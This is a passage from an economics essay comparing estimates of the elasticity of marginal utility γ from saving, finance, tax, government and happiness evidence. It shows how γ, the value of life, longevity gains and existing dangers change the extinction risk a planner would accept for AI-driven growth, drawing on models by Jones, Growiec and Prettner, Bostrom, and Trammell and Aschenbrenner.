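Averaging γ rather than ψ matters a great deal when more precise studies get more weight. Suppose one study estimates ψ at 1 with a standard error of 0.5, and another estimates it at 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. The usual conversion gives a γ of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 for the first study and a γ of 10 with a standard error of 5 for the second. If weights are inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, the second study gets 100 times the weight of the first in an average of ψ, but only a hundredth of its weight in an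 average of γ.

| | Weight of first study relative to second | Pooled γ | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ψ, then convert | 1 to 100 | 9.2 | 0.2% |
| Convert, then average γ | 100 to 1 | 1.1 | 27% |

Negative estimates also pull the average down. A ψ of −0.05 is most likely a noisy measurement of a small positive ψ, which would mean a very high γ, but it converts to a γ of −20. About 14 percent of the saving estimates in Acland and Greenberg's data are negative. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of all estimates left their average unchanged, so extreme values alone don't explain the low result, but trimming can't undo the weighting.

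Acland and Greenberg argue that publication bias can't have kept many saving estimates out of the literature, because more than half of the published ones are statistically insignificant. They also calculate that it would take about 100 missing studies with extreme results to move the average to the edge of its interval. But estimates can also be missing from published studies, since a paper can leave out regressions with unwelcome results. Counting insignificant results also doesn't address Havranek's evidence, which is that the published estimates are lopsided.

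As a summary of how people save, 3 therefore seems better than 1.61, though both figures inherit the weaknesses of the saving regressions.

### Risk aversion measured separately from ψ

Most of the studies that Havranek used assume isoelastic utility, so they can't tell an attitude to risk from an attitude to time. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, kept only studies that separate the two, usually with Epstein–Zin preferences. They found 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion in 92 studies. The details are in the 2022 working paper, where Elminejad and colleagues sorted the studies by the kind of journal that published them:

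| | Average estimate | Median estimate | Average corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (58 studies) | 7.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Finance (34 studies) | 45 | 17.8 | 2 to 7 |

Publication bias inflates the average estimate about sevenfold in both literatures, but it has opposite effects on γ. Studies of risk aversion estimate γ directly, so discarding negative and insignificant results leaves high values of γ. In the saving literature, discarding such results leaves high values of ψ, which imply low values of γ. Correcting for the bias therefore lowers γ in the risk-aversion literature and raises it in the saving literature.

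Elminejad and colleagues used several methods that don't assume a linear relationship between estimates and standard errors. The methods give different results for finance studies, which is why the range there is 2 to 7. Finance studies tend to rely almost entirely on asset prices, while economics studies more often look at the whole economy. Studies of shareholders find lower risk aversion than studies of the whole population, as Mankiw and Zeldes also found.

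Elminejad and colleagues warn against reading the corrected average of 1 in economics as support for logarithmic utility and a tolerated risk of 36 percent. Logarithmic utility also requires ψ to be 1, and the best estimate of ψ is around one third. People with a relative risk aversion of 1 and a ψ of one third dislike gambles much less than they dislike uneven consumption over time, so no single γ describes them. In finance, the range for risk aversion includes 3, so an isoelastic formula with a γ of 3 fits the estimates of both risk aversion and ψ reasonably well.

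We can put both numbers into the Epstein–Zin formula, giving death the value of a very low income so that v is still 6. The results are new calculations with Jones's growth and discount rates:

| Relative risk aversion | Tolerated risk if ψ is 1/3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% |
| 7 | 0.1% |

With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept a quarter as much risk as under logarithmic utility, because a low ψ makes very fast growth much less valuable. The last row deserves little trust, because keeping v at 6 with a risk aversion of 7 implies that anyone who consumes less than about $21,900 a year would be better off dead.

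### Values that governments use

Freeman and Groom's review for the Treasury put the plausible range for γ at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 in place of Britain's separate values of 1.3 for inequality and 1 for discounting. They didn't adopt the British pooled estimate of 1.53 because it is based partly on private saving and insurance, which they consider less direct evidence of how society should value consumption than taxes and happiness surveys (*Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, 2026). In their own survey, the median answer was 1 among all respondents and 1.4 among experts.

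They also suggest checking a value of γ against its consequences for redistribution. If £100 is taken from one person to help someone with half the income, a γ of 1 implies that the transfer is worthwhile as long as no more than £50 is lost on the way. The limit is £58 at a γ of 1.25 and £75 at 2. Anyone who finds a limit unreasonable has a reason to reject that γ as a guide to redistribution, but that judgement tells them little about how much happier they would be with ten times their income.

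Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported that the Treasury announced a lower discount rate on 4 September 2026. According to the University of York (2026), the cut was from 3.5 to 3 percent, the rate the review recommended for most projects. That rate is very weak evidence about γ. Freeman and Groom's version of the Ramsey rule gives a risk-free rate of 1.875 percent with a γ of 1.25, and would give 1.5 percent with a γ of 1. They settled on 2 percent after comparing their result with government bond yields and other evidence, then added 1 percent for risk.

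In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget set γ at 1.4 in 2023, in guidance that let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. At that value, a dollar counts 4.7 times as much for a household on $25,000 as for one on the median income of $75,000, and less than a tenth as much for one on $400,000. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights. In 2025 the government revoked the guidance and restored the 2003 version, which Hammitt notes doesn't endorse weighting. The revocation reflects a dispute about whether agencies should weight benefits at all, so it isn't evidence that 1.4 was wrong.

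Acland and Greenberg don't apply their own formula at every income either. With their γ of 1.61, it gives a household with an income of $5,000 a weight of about 82. To avoid controversy, they limit weights in applied work to between 0.5 and 5. The lower limit already applies at about one and a half times the median income.

### The tolerated risk for each value of γ

With Jones's numbers for growth, discounting and the value of life, his formula for a one-time risk simplifies to

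δ* = 1 − (6 + 1/γ) / (6 + 5/(5γ − 4)).

The 6 is v, the value of a year of life today. Ordinary growth of 2 percent adds 1/γ to the value of an average future year, after discounting, and growth of 10 percent adds 5/(5γ − 4). If γ is 1, fast growth adds 5 and ordinary growth adds 1. If γ is 3, they add 0.45 and 0.33, so a planner has little to gain from gambling on fast growth. The risks in the table are calculated from this formula and don't appear in the studies.

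| γ | Source of the value | Tolerated risk for 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | Chetty's average from labour supply, 0.71 | any risk below 100% |
| 0.9 | For comparison | 56% |
| 1 | British discounting guidance before the 2026 review | 36% |
| 1.18 | Acland and Greenberg, lower limit | 21% |
| 1.25 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 17% |
| 1.3 | British income weights | 15% |
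| 1.4 | US guidance of 2023 | 12% |
| 1.61 | Acland and Greenberg, average | 8.5% |
| 2.05 | Acland and Greenberg, upper limit | 4.6% |
| 3 | Havranek, corrected for publication bias | 1.9% |
| 5 | Second most common assumption in the studies that Elminejad and colleagues collected | 0.6% |
| 10 | Most common assumption in those studies | 0.14% |

All of these figures depend on v being 6 as well as on γ.

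An error in γ changes the tolerated risk more if the true value is below the estimate than if it is above. Using Acland and Greenberg's lower limit instead of their average adds 12 percentage points to the tolerated risk, while using their upper limit subtracts only 4. A planner who considers the average and the two limits equally likely, and who averages welfare over the three, would therefore accept a risk of 12 percent instead of the 8.5 percent implied by the average alone.

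If uncertainty about γ follows a bell curve with Acland and Greenberg's average and confidence interval, there is roughly a 1 in 7,600 chance that γ is below 0.8. Permanent 10 percent growth has infinite value in that range, so even this small chance would make the planner accept any risk short of certain extinction. To avoid this absurd result, a planner has to limit the possible gain before averaging over values of γ, for example by assuming that fast growth eventually ends.

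### Whether choices can reveal wellbeing

The meta-analyses rest almost entirely on choices about saving and risk. Hammitt argues that such choices can't show how fast the benefit of extra income diminishes, however many studies we pool. He cites Acland and Greenberg as an example of this mistake.

Suppose someone considers an even chance of consuming $20,000 or $80,000 a year exactly as good as a certain $40,000. Logarithmic utility describes how they rank this gamble against certain amounts, but it may not measure their wellbeing. If it did, going from $20,000 to $40,000 would improve their life as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. But their wellbeing might instead be −1/c, where c is consumption. The first increase would then improve their life twice as much as the second, and γ for wellbeing would be 2. They could still consider the gamble equivalent to $40,000, because people don't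 have to rank gambles by average wellbeing.

Hammitt makes the same point about saving. A person might spread consumption evenly over the years because extra money benefits them less in rich years, or because they like a smooth path for its own sake. For example, the square-root planner from the discussion of Epstein–Zin preferences saves exactly as Jones's planner does when there is no risk, but accepts a lower risk of extinction. Data on riskless saving therefore could not distinguish between the two planners.

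The legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher John Broome defend the use of gambles. They accept what Hammitt calls the Bernoulli axiom, that people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself, so an even chance of a wellbeing of 4 or 6 is as good as a certain 5. In the example above, this rules out −1/c and leaves the logarithm. Broome makes the axiom part of how he defines measured wellbeing. Adler uses it to conclude that people's choices between gambles and their judgments about differences in wellbeing produce the same scale.

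Their reply is consistent, but it means that someone who avoids gambles because uncertainty makes them miserable would count as gaining little from being rich. It also requires people's choices to fit expected utility, and their answers to survey questions often don't. The respondents whose average γ was 6.6 for one set of jobs and 24.4 for another don't have a single utility function that we could interpret as wellbeing.

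Hammitt's objection has less force if we only want to know what risk people would accept for themselves. Choosing between AI and no AI is a gamble, like taking the small risks of death from which economists calculate the value of life. If people made consistent choices about such gambles, we could predict the risk they would accept without knowing how their wellbeing changes with income. A planner who adds up benefits across people does need to know this, because the sum requires comparing how much each person gains.

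The questions about gambles over lifetime income are best suited to predicting what people would accept, while happiness surveys are better suited to adding up wellbeing. Hammitt would let happiness surveys inform the choice of weights, but he thinks the choice is ultimately a matter of judgment.

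## How the value of life, longer lives and existing dangers change the answer

The risk a planner tolerates depends on how much people lose by dying, as well as on γ. Jones's basic one-time model sets v, the value of a year of life, at six years of consumption. It also assumes that AI benefits people only by speeding up growth, and that a world without AI faces no risk of extinction. Changing some of these assumptions can change the tolerated risk as much as moving γ from 1 to 2.

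### A higher or lower value of life

With v left open, Jones's formula for the tolerated risk at 10 percent growth becomes

δ* = [5/(5γ − 4) − 1/γ] / [v + 5/(5γ − 4)].

The top line is what survivors gain from AI, and the bottom line is everything humanity stakes to get it. With γ = 2, the gain in an average future year is worth a third of today's annual consumption whatever v is. Doubling v nearly doubles the stake, so it nearly halves the tolerated risk. The formula gives these results:

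| γ | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, a v of 3 corresponds to a VSL of about $5 million, and a v of 12 to about $19 million. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate by Peter Klenow and colleagues that v was roughly 5 in the United States in 2019. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use about 4, because their planner acts for every country advanced enough to deploy dangerous technology, and people in most of those countries are poorer than Americans. At a v of 4, the tolerated risk is 44 percent with log utility and 6.9 percent with a γ of 2.

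Within this range, v affects the tolerated risk less than γ does. Raising v from 3 to 12 divides that risk by 2 to 3.5, while raising γ from 1 to 2 divides it by 6 to 9.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts so little risk

A model can have a much larger v if it doesn't tie v to what people pay for safety. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's paper chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and a world run by AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. In their main case, the AI raises growth to 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, and a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The planner tolerates a 45 percent risk if γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and 0.001 percent if γ is 2. One passage in the April 2026 version misprints the figure for a γ of 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, but the table behind it lists a probability of 0.0028, and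 the discussion section gives 0.28 percent.

The figures for a γ of 1.5 and 2 are far below the 10 and 4.9 percent that Jones's formula gives, even though faster growth should make the planner accept more risk. The reason is how Growiec and Prettner fix the value of life. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level and give a person at that level the same utility as a dead person, which is zero. Their utility function then implies

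v = (c^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1), or v = log c when γ is 1.

We can recover the starting level of consumption from their results. With γ = 1, growth of 30 percent adds 0.30/0.03 = 10 to the value of an average future year, and ordinary growth adds 0.0175/0.03 = 0.58. If v is the value of a year at the starting level of consumption, a tolerated risk of 45.36 percent means that (10 − 0.58)/(v + 10) = 0.4536. So v is 10.76, and starting consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. The results for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 imply the same figure. It looks like American consumption per person in dollars, in which case subsistence would be a dollar a year.

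Raising γ from 1 to 2 in this model therefore also raises v from about 11 to about 47,000. At the higher v, a year of life would be worth $1.9 billion to someone who consumes $40,000. In the next table, the columns for a v of 6 are new calculations that use Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates. The dates refer to a different choice in their paper, in which AI is certain to kill everyone eventually and the planner decides the earliest acceptable date for that.

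| γ | v in their model | Tolerated immediate risk | The same if v is 6 | Earliest acceptable extinction | The same if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% | 42 years | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% | 196 years | 63 years |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% | 379 years | 85 years |

If v stayed at 11, raising γ from 1 to 2 would lower the tolerated risk about tenfold, from 45 to 4.6 percent. But v also rises, which lowers the tolerated risk another 4,000-fold. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a realistic γ would avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe, but their conclusion depends mostly on a very high value of life. If γ is 1.5, that value is about 70 times the one implied by what people pay for safety, and if γ is 2, it is thousands of times higher.

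Their argument for spending more on AI safety is more robust. With a γ of 1, their planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of annual consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction from a world growing at 30 percent. With a v of 6, the planner would still give up 80 percent.

Jones's way of fixing the value of life implies that, with v held at 6 and a γ of 2, life becomes worthless once income falls to $5,700 a year. Growiec and Prettner's curve makes life worth living for everyone, but at γ = 2 it implies a VSL of about $75 billion. No isoelastic curve with a γ of 2 gives sensible values for both the VSL and the income at which life becomes worthless. With v at 6, that income falls to $2,500 if γ is 1.5, about $1,000 if it is 1.25, and about $100 if it is 1. These results are a reason to doubt that γ is as high as 2 at every income between poverty and affluence,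 although it could still be 2 at incomes above today's.

### How the value of life rises with income

The same theory predicts how much more people will pay for safety as they get richer, which provides a further check on γ. In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so

income elasticity of the value of life = γ + 1/v.

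If v is 6, the elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) with respect to consumption is 1.17 for a γ of 1 and 2.17 for a γ of 2. Suppose the VSL is $10 million for an average American. For someone who consumes half as much, the formula predicts $4.4 million if γ is 1 and $2.1 million if γ is 2.

Comparisons between richer and poorer people at the same date usually find that VSL rises much less steeply with income. The elasticity of about 0.6 mentioned earlier, which implies a γ of only 0.4, would put the poorer person's VSL at $6.6 million.

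Studies of how the value of life changes over time point to a higher γ. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated in 2004 that between 1940 and 1980, the value of life in the United States rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in national income per person. With a v of 6, this implies a γ of 1.3 to 1.5 and a tolerated risk of 10 to 14 percent.

Both kinds of evidence may be biased. A worker's pay this year is a noisy measure of what they can afford over a lifetime, and this noise makes the value of life look less sensitive to income than it is. Estimates over time could overstate the sensitivity, because attitudes to danger, safety laws and the kinds of job people do all changed between 1940 and 1980. The comparison over time is closer to the planner's problem, in which everyone becomes richer together. But even the higher estimates are below the 2.17 that a γ of 2 requires.

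### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's model, each additional year of life is worth as much as the last, apart from discounting, while each additional unit of consumption is worth less.

Jones's 2 percent discount rate includes a 1 percent annual death rate. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years and the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent. A constant stream of utility is then worth 1/0.015, or 67 times a single year's utility, instead of 50 times. Total welfare rises by a third even if nobody gets richer, and a planner would accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, for that gain. Faster growth adds a little more. Jones reports the rows for a v of 6, and the other two are new calculations.

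| | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01, v = 6 | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2, v = 3 | 8.7% | 32% |
| γ = 2, v = 6 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 2, v = 12 | 2.6% | 27% |
| γ = 3, v = 6 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, the decision depends mainly on the prospect of much longer lives, and neither γ nor v makes much difference. Growiec and Prettner's planner with a γ of 2 would refuse a 1 in 80,000 risk in return for 30 percent growth. But the same planner would accept a risk of about 17 percent if AI lowered the death rate enough to cut the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent.

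Doubling life expectancy is an ambitious assumption. If AI added only ten years to the 100-year life expectancy Jones starts from, the tolerated risk for a γ of 2 would be 9.3 percent. Jones also keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the additional people as a benefit. He shows that tolerance for high risk doesn't depend on this extra growth. If the same number of people were born every year, a planner who doesn't discount would still accept up to a 50 percent risk to double the length of their lives.

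The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he counts only people who are already alive and asks what would maximise their life expectancy. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could develop treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose annual risk of dying is about 0.07 percent in rich countries. At that death rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average, so launching the AI raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

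γ plays no part in that calculation, because it leaves out consumption. The result depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years at 3 percent, even the full 1,400 years would justify a risk of only about 44 percent. Bostrom also allows for each extra year being worth less to someone who already expects to live a long time. He uses the isoelastic formula with a parameter of 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics. This number measures curvature over years of life, so it is not an estimate of γ and doesn't conflict with values above 1. Someone with a parameter of 0.26 would accept up to a 40 percent risk of death to double their remaining lifespan.

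The 97 percent is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not offer it as a policy. He deliberately leaves out everyone who would be born if humanity survived. Including them greatly increases what humanity would lose, though it can also increase what it would gain.

### Discounting the future less

A planner who cares more about future generations discounts less, and whether this makes them more or less cautious depends on γ. If the discount rate falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the tolerated risk for 10 percent growth rises from 36 to 60 percent with log utility, but falls from 4.9 to 2.4 percent with a γ of 2. With log utility, the advantage of the faster path keeps growing, and a patient planner gives more weight to the distant years when it is largest. With a γ of 2, people on the ordinary path also get close to the ceiling on utility within a few centuries, so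 AI only brings forward improvements that would have happened anyway, while risking the loss of everything after them.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures consistently support this only when γ is 1 or less. If γ is 1.5 and growth is 30 percent, the tolerated risk in their table falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent when the discount rate falls from 3 to 0.2 percent.

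Jones reports the same effect for infinite consumption. Cutting the discount rate to 0.55 percent lowers the tolerated risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2 and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent when γ is 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the tolerated risk rises to 91 percent for both values of γ.

That 91 percent comes from the ratio of two very small discount rates, 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable with AI. The calculation assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would instead halve it after a century, the tolerated risk would be 39 percent for a γ of 2 and 10 percent growth. A planner who gives great weight to the distant future can't reasonably assume that medicine without AI will never achieve the same reduction.

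### Waiting for safer AI

Jones's planner must adopt the AI now or never. If AI is becoming safer, a third option is to wait, although people would go without faster growth in the meantime. Suppose that adopting AI today carries a 2 percent risk of extinction. In Jones's one-time model, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least 0.7 percentage points when γ is 1, or at least 0.16 points when γ is 2. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the minimum reduction when γ is 2 rises to about 0.6 points, because some people who die during the delay might have lived much longer with the AI. These thresholds are new calculations from Jones's numbers.

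Houlden's extension of Jones's paper studies delay when the danger lasts for as long as the AI runs. In the model, the AI raises growth to 30 percent and carries a 1 percent annual risk, which a six-month pause lowers by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause reduced welfare in most of the cases Houlden tried. It helped only when γ was low and either the planner discounted little or the pause cut the risk by a tenth. The pause raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent at best and lowered it by around 0.4 percent at worst.

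Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which lowered the annual risk to 0.6 and 0.27 percent, but in many cases the best choice was no pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall, and that a new version found worthwhile pauses the original table had missed. Houlden had originally concluded that pausing is worthwhile only when safety improves quickly and the planner either has a low γ or discounts the future little, but the correction makes that conclusion unreliable.

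Bostrom also finds that waiting is often worthwhile, though usually not for long. The longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress soon removes most of the danger and very slow progress gives people little reason to wait. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

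### When standing still is also dangerous

Humanity already faces other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and AI could make them better or worse. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this figure for the present and trace it to Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. A constant annual risk works like a higher discount rate, so it fits easily into Jones's formula. These are again new calculations, for 10 percent growth and a v of 6:

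| Effect of AI on the existing 0.1% annual risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 31% | 0.3% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 35% | 5.0% |
| Removes it | 40% | 9.6% |

For a planner with a γ of 2, removing the existing danger is worth about as much as all the extra growth. Growiec and Prettner doubt that removing it should count for much. They estimate that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural hazards, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred. They think AI without any guarantee of alignment could reduce it to decades. If the existing risk is 0.01 percent a year, removing it raises the risk that a planner with a γ of 2 would tolerate to only 5.4 percent.

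Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more broadly, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, that if any dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people living with it forever, and even a small annual risk eventually becomes a near certainty. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about 1 in 20,000. Humanity has a long future only if the annual risk falls towards zero, so it matters how quickly people can reach a safer state.

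Suppose civilisation has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology with an annual risk of 0.1 percent. If that takes 100 years at the present rate of progress, the total risk is 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk is 4.9 percent. Faster progress may bring more dangerous years sooner, but it also shortens the time spent at each level of danger.

Nothing so far guarantees that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, which sets out the model in detail, gives an economic reason to expect it. New technology raises both the consumption people could have and the annual risk. A planner can lower the risk by giving up some consumption, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying for pandemic detection. The planner keeps doing so until the last 1 percent of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would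 buy. That 1 percent adds utility in proportion to c × u′(c), or c^(1−γ). What happens as people get richer depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, the last 1 percent of consumption adds less and less utility, while the value of survival approaches a ceiling. The planner spends a growing share of income on safety, and the annual risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.
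- If γ is exactly 1, the annual risk falls in proportion to 1/time. That is too slow, because the total risk still adds up without limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually.
- If γ is below 1, the annual risk levels off above zero.

The threshold at γ = 1 therefore matters here too, but for a different reason. In Jones's model, a high γ makes growth a poor reason to accept AI risk, whereas here it means that growth makes people safer, because those who gain little from more consumption will spend their money on staying alive.

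In the 2024 paper's example, γ is 1.5, growth and the discount rate are both 2 percent, and v is 4 today. The annual risk is now 0.1 percent, rises for about 25 more years, and then declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Even with the best policy, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is only about 65 percent, because a planner who discounts at 2 percent gives the distant future little weight. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the annual risk halves every 173 years. With the other settings unchanged, it would halve every 104 years if γ were 2 and every 69 if γ were 3.

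Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the numbers to produce a risk of 0.1 percent today and a peak soon afterwards, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The crucial assumption is that safety spending can more than offset the new dangers without making people poorer than they were. If it can't, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero.

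The philosopher David Thorstad criticised a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, he objected that consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The later model partly addresses this by letting technology raise the risk directly. It still assumes that governments will spend enough on safety, but a single country might spend too little on safety that benefits everyone, however rich it becomes.

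The argument is also weaker for dangers that come from developing a technology than for those that come from living with it. Jones's one-time risk is of the first kind, and a planner can avoid it completely by never switching on the AI. According to a passage from the newer paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), moving a risky experiment to an earlier date doesn't change the total risk. If running many experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. The growth rate that minimises total risk is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

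Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this rate could easily be high, and that below it there is no conflict between consumption and survival. But their result applies when all technologies advance together. A government may be able to speed up vaccines while slowing down tools for engineering pathogens, and according to the 2024 paper, this could reduce risk more than changing the overall pace. Similarly, evidence that growth in general makes people safer isn't enough to justify a particular AI system that raises growth to 10 percent but might kill everyone on the day it starts.

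## Whether the estimates apply to very large gains and to extinction

In Jones's first model, a planner with log utility runs the AI until people consume 55 times as much as they do today. Hardly any of the evidence on γ comes from changes in consumption that large. Most of the evidence also comes from choices about personal risks, while extinction would kill everyone at once. A planner who relies on the estimates therefore has to assume that γ stays the same at much higher incomes, and that people's attitudes to personal risks are a guide to how much risk of extinction to accept.

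### The range of consumption behind each estimate

| Evidence | Range it covers |
|---|---|
| Saving and interest rates | Changes of a few percent from one year to the next |
| Share prices | Typical yearly changes of 3 to 4 percent; falls of 15 to 64 percent in disaster models |
| Hypothetical jobs | From a quarter of present income to twice as much |
| The decline in working hours | A roughly sixfold rise over a century |
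| Happiness surveys | Most incomes within a country, without the highest and lowest 5 percent |
| British income tax | Earnings from just above the tax-free allowance to £1.94 million |

The tax schedule covers the widest range of incomes, but it reflects a government's priorities more than anyone's marginal utility. Only the data on working hours come from a whole society becoming several times richer.

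How much this matters depends on γ. In Jones's one-time model, 10 percent growth raises consumption tenfold in 23 years and 55-fold in 40. If γ is 2, people receive 43 percent of the discounted gain over ordinary growth in the first 23 years and 70 percent in the first 40. If γ is 1 (log utility), they receive 8 and 19 percent over the same periods, and half of the gain comes after year 84, when they would consume more than 4,000 times as much as today. The 36 percent risk tolerated under log utility therefore depends mostly on incomes about which we have no evidence. The 4.9 percent risk tolerated when γ is 2 depends less on such incomes, although it assumes that they would add very little utility.

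Differences of about 55-fold already exist between countries, as Jones notes that Americans live about 50 times better than people in the least developed nations. If v is 6 and γ is 2 at every level of consumption, life at a fiftieth of American consumption would be far worse than death. If γ has to change within that range to avoid that conclusion, it could also change over the next 50-fold rise.

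### How risk aversion changes with wealth

If relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, the simplest theory of investment predicts that rich and poor people put the same fraction of their wealth into risky assets. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2008 that American households hardly changed this fraction when their liquid wealth rose or fell. That fits a constant γ, but they also found that households are slow to adjust their investments.

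In a 2014 paper, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini compared Swedish twins who owned risky assets. When one twin had 1 percent more financial wealth than the other, the share of it held in risky assets was about 0.2 percent larger on average, which suggests that people become less risk-averse as they get richer. If this pattern continued over a 55-fold rise in wealth, a γ of 2 would fall to about 0.9, but it probably wouldn't, because the effect was weaker among wealthier people.

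The formula γ + 1/v for the income elasticity of the VSL provides another check, because it holds at each income even if γ varies. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, put the elasticity from meta-analyses at 0.7 to 1.5. With v at 6, this implies that γ is between about 0.5 and 1.3 today. Existing studies don't settle whether the elasticity is 1 or 1.5 at every income. If it is 1, v never rises and utility has no ceiling. If it is 1.5, γ rises towards 1.5 and the ceiling is about 40 percent above today's utility.

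### Curves that mislead at today's income

A utility function can have a γ of 1 today and still have a ceiling. Suppose marginal utility is 1/(1 + c)², where c is consumption and equals 1 today. Then γ is 2c/(1 + c), which is 1 today and approaches 2 as people get richer. A function can also have a γ of 2 today and no ceiling. If marginal utility is half of 1/c plus half of 1/c³, the second term soon becomes negligible as consumption grows, and utility becomes approximately logarithmic. The tolerated risks below use Jones's growth and discount rates, with v at 6 today.

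| Marginal utility | γ today | γ at 10 times today's consumption | Ceiling on utility | Tolerated risk for 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + c)² | 1 | 1.8 | one third above today's | 10% |
| ½ × (1/c + 1/c³) | 2 | 1.02 | none | 24% |

The planner with the lower γ today accepts less than half as much risk as the other, but would accept more if both planners' γ were constant. A study of people whose consumption stays within 10 percent of today's average would find a γ of 0.95 to 1.05 on the first curve and 1.9 to 2.1 on the second, so there would be little chance of detecting the change in γ.

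### New products

All these curves treat consumption as a single quantity. The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, argues that this is a mistake when comparing distant periods. He imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less to people's lives, and might conclude that utility has a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today probably lives better than anyone could with unlimited horses and nothing else. The utility from today's goods may also have a ceiling, which new kinds of goods may raise.

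In Trammell's model, people can buy a range of L different products, all at the same price, and each product adds isoelastic utility with a γ above 1. A person who consumes C in total divides it equally, so they consume C/L of each product. Their utility is

L × (1 − (C/L)^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1).

The ceiling is L/(γ − 1). A wider range of products raises it by increasing L, but more consumption only brings people closer to it. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't increase L, because people could already buy two loaves.

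An extra dollar buys slightly more of every product, so marginal utility depends on consumption per product and equals (C/L)^(−γ). If C and L both double, the next dollar is worth as much as before. Otherwise its value falls each year by γ times the growth of C/L, which is consumption growth minus product growth. The Ramsey rule therefore becomes

interest = impatience + γ × (consumption growth − product growth).

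Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, impatience is 1 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The ordinary Ramsey rule gives a γ of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If the range of products grows by 1 percent a year, the true γ is (5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 4.

With a γ of 4, a v of 6 and no new products, even unlimited consumption would improve a year of life by only one eighteenth. But after 69 years of growth at these rates, people consume four times as much and choose from twice as many products, and a year of life is 110 percent better than today. The ordinary formula with a γ of 2 would give an improvement of 12.5 percent.

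The tolerated risk then depends on whether AI would invent new kinds of goods or mostly produce more of the existing ones. These calculations keep γ at 4 and v at 6, and assume that AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent:

| Product growth with AI (1% without it) | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
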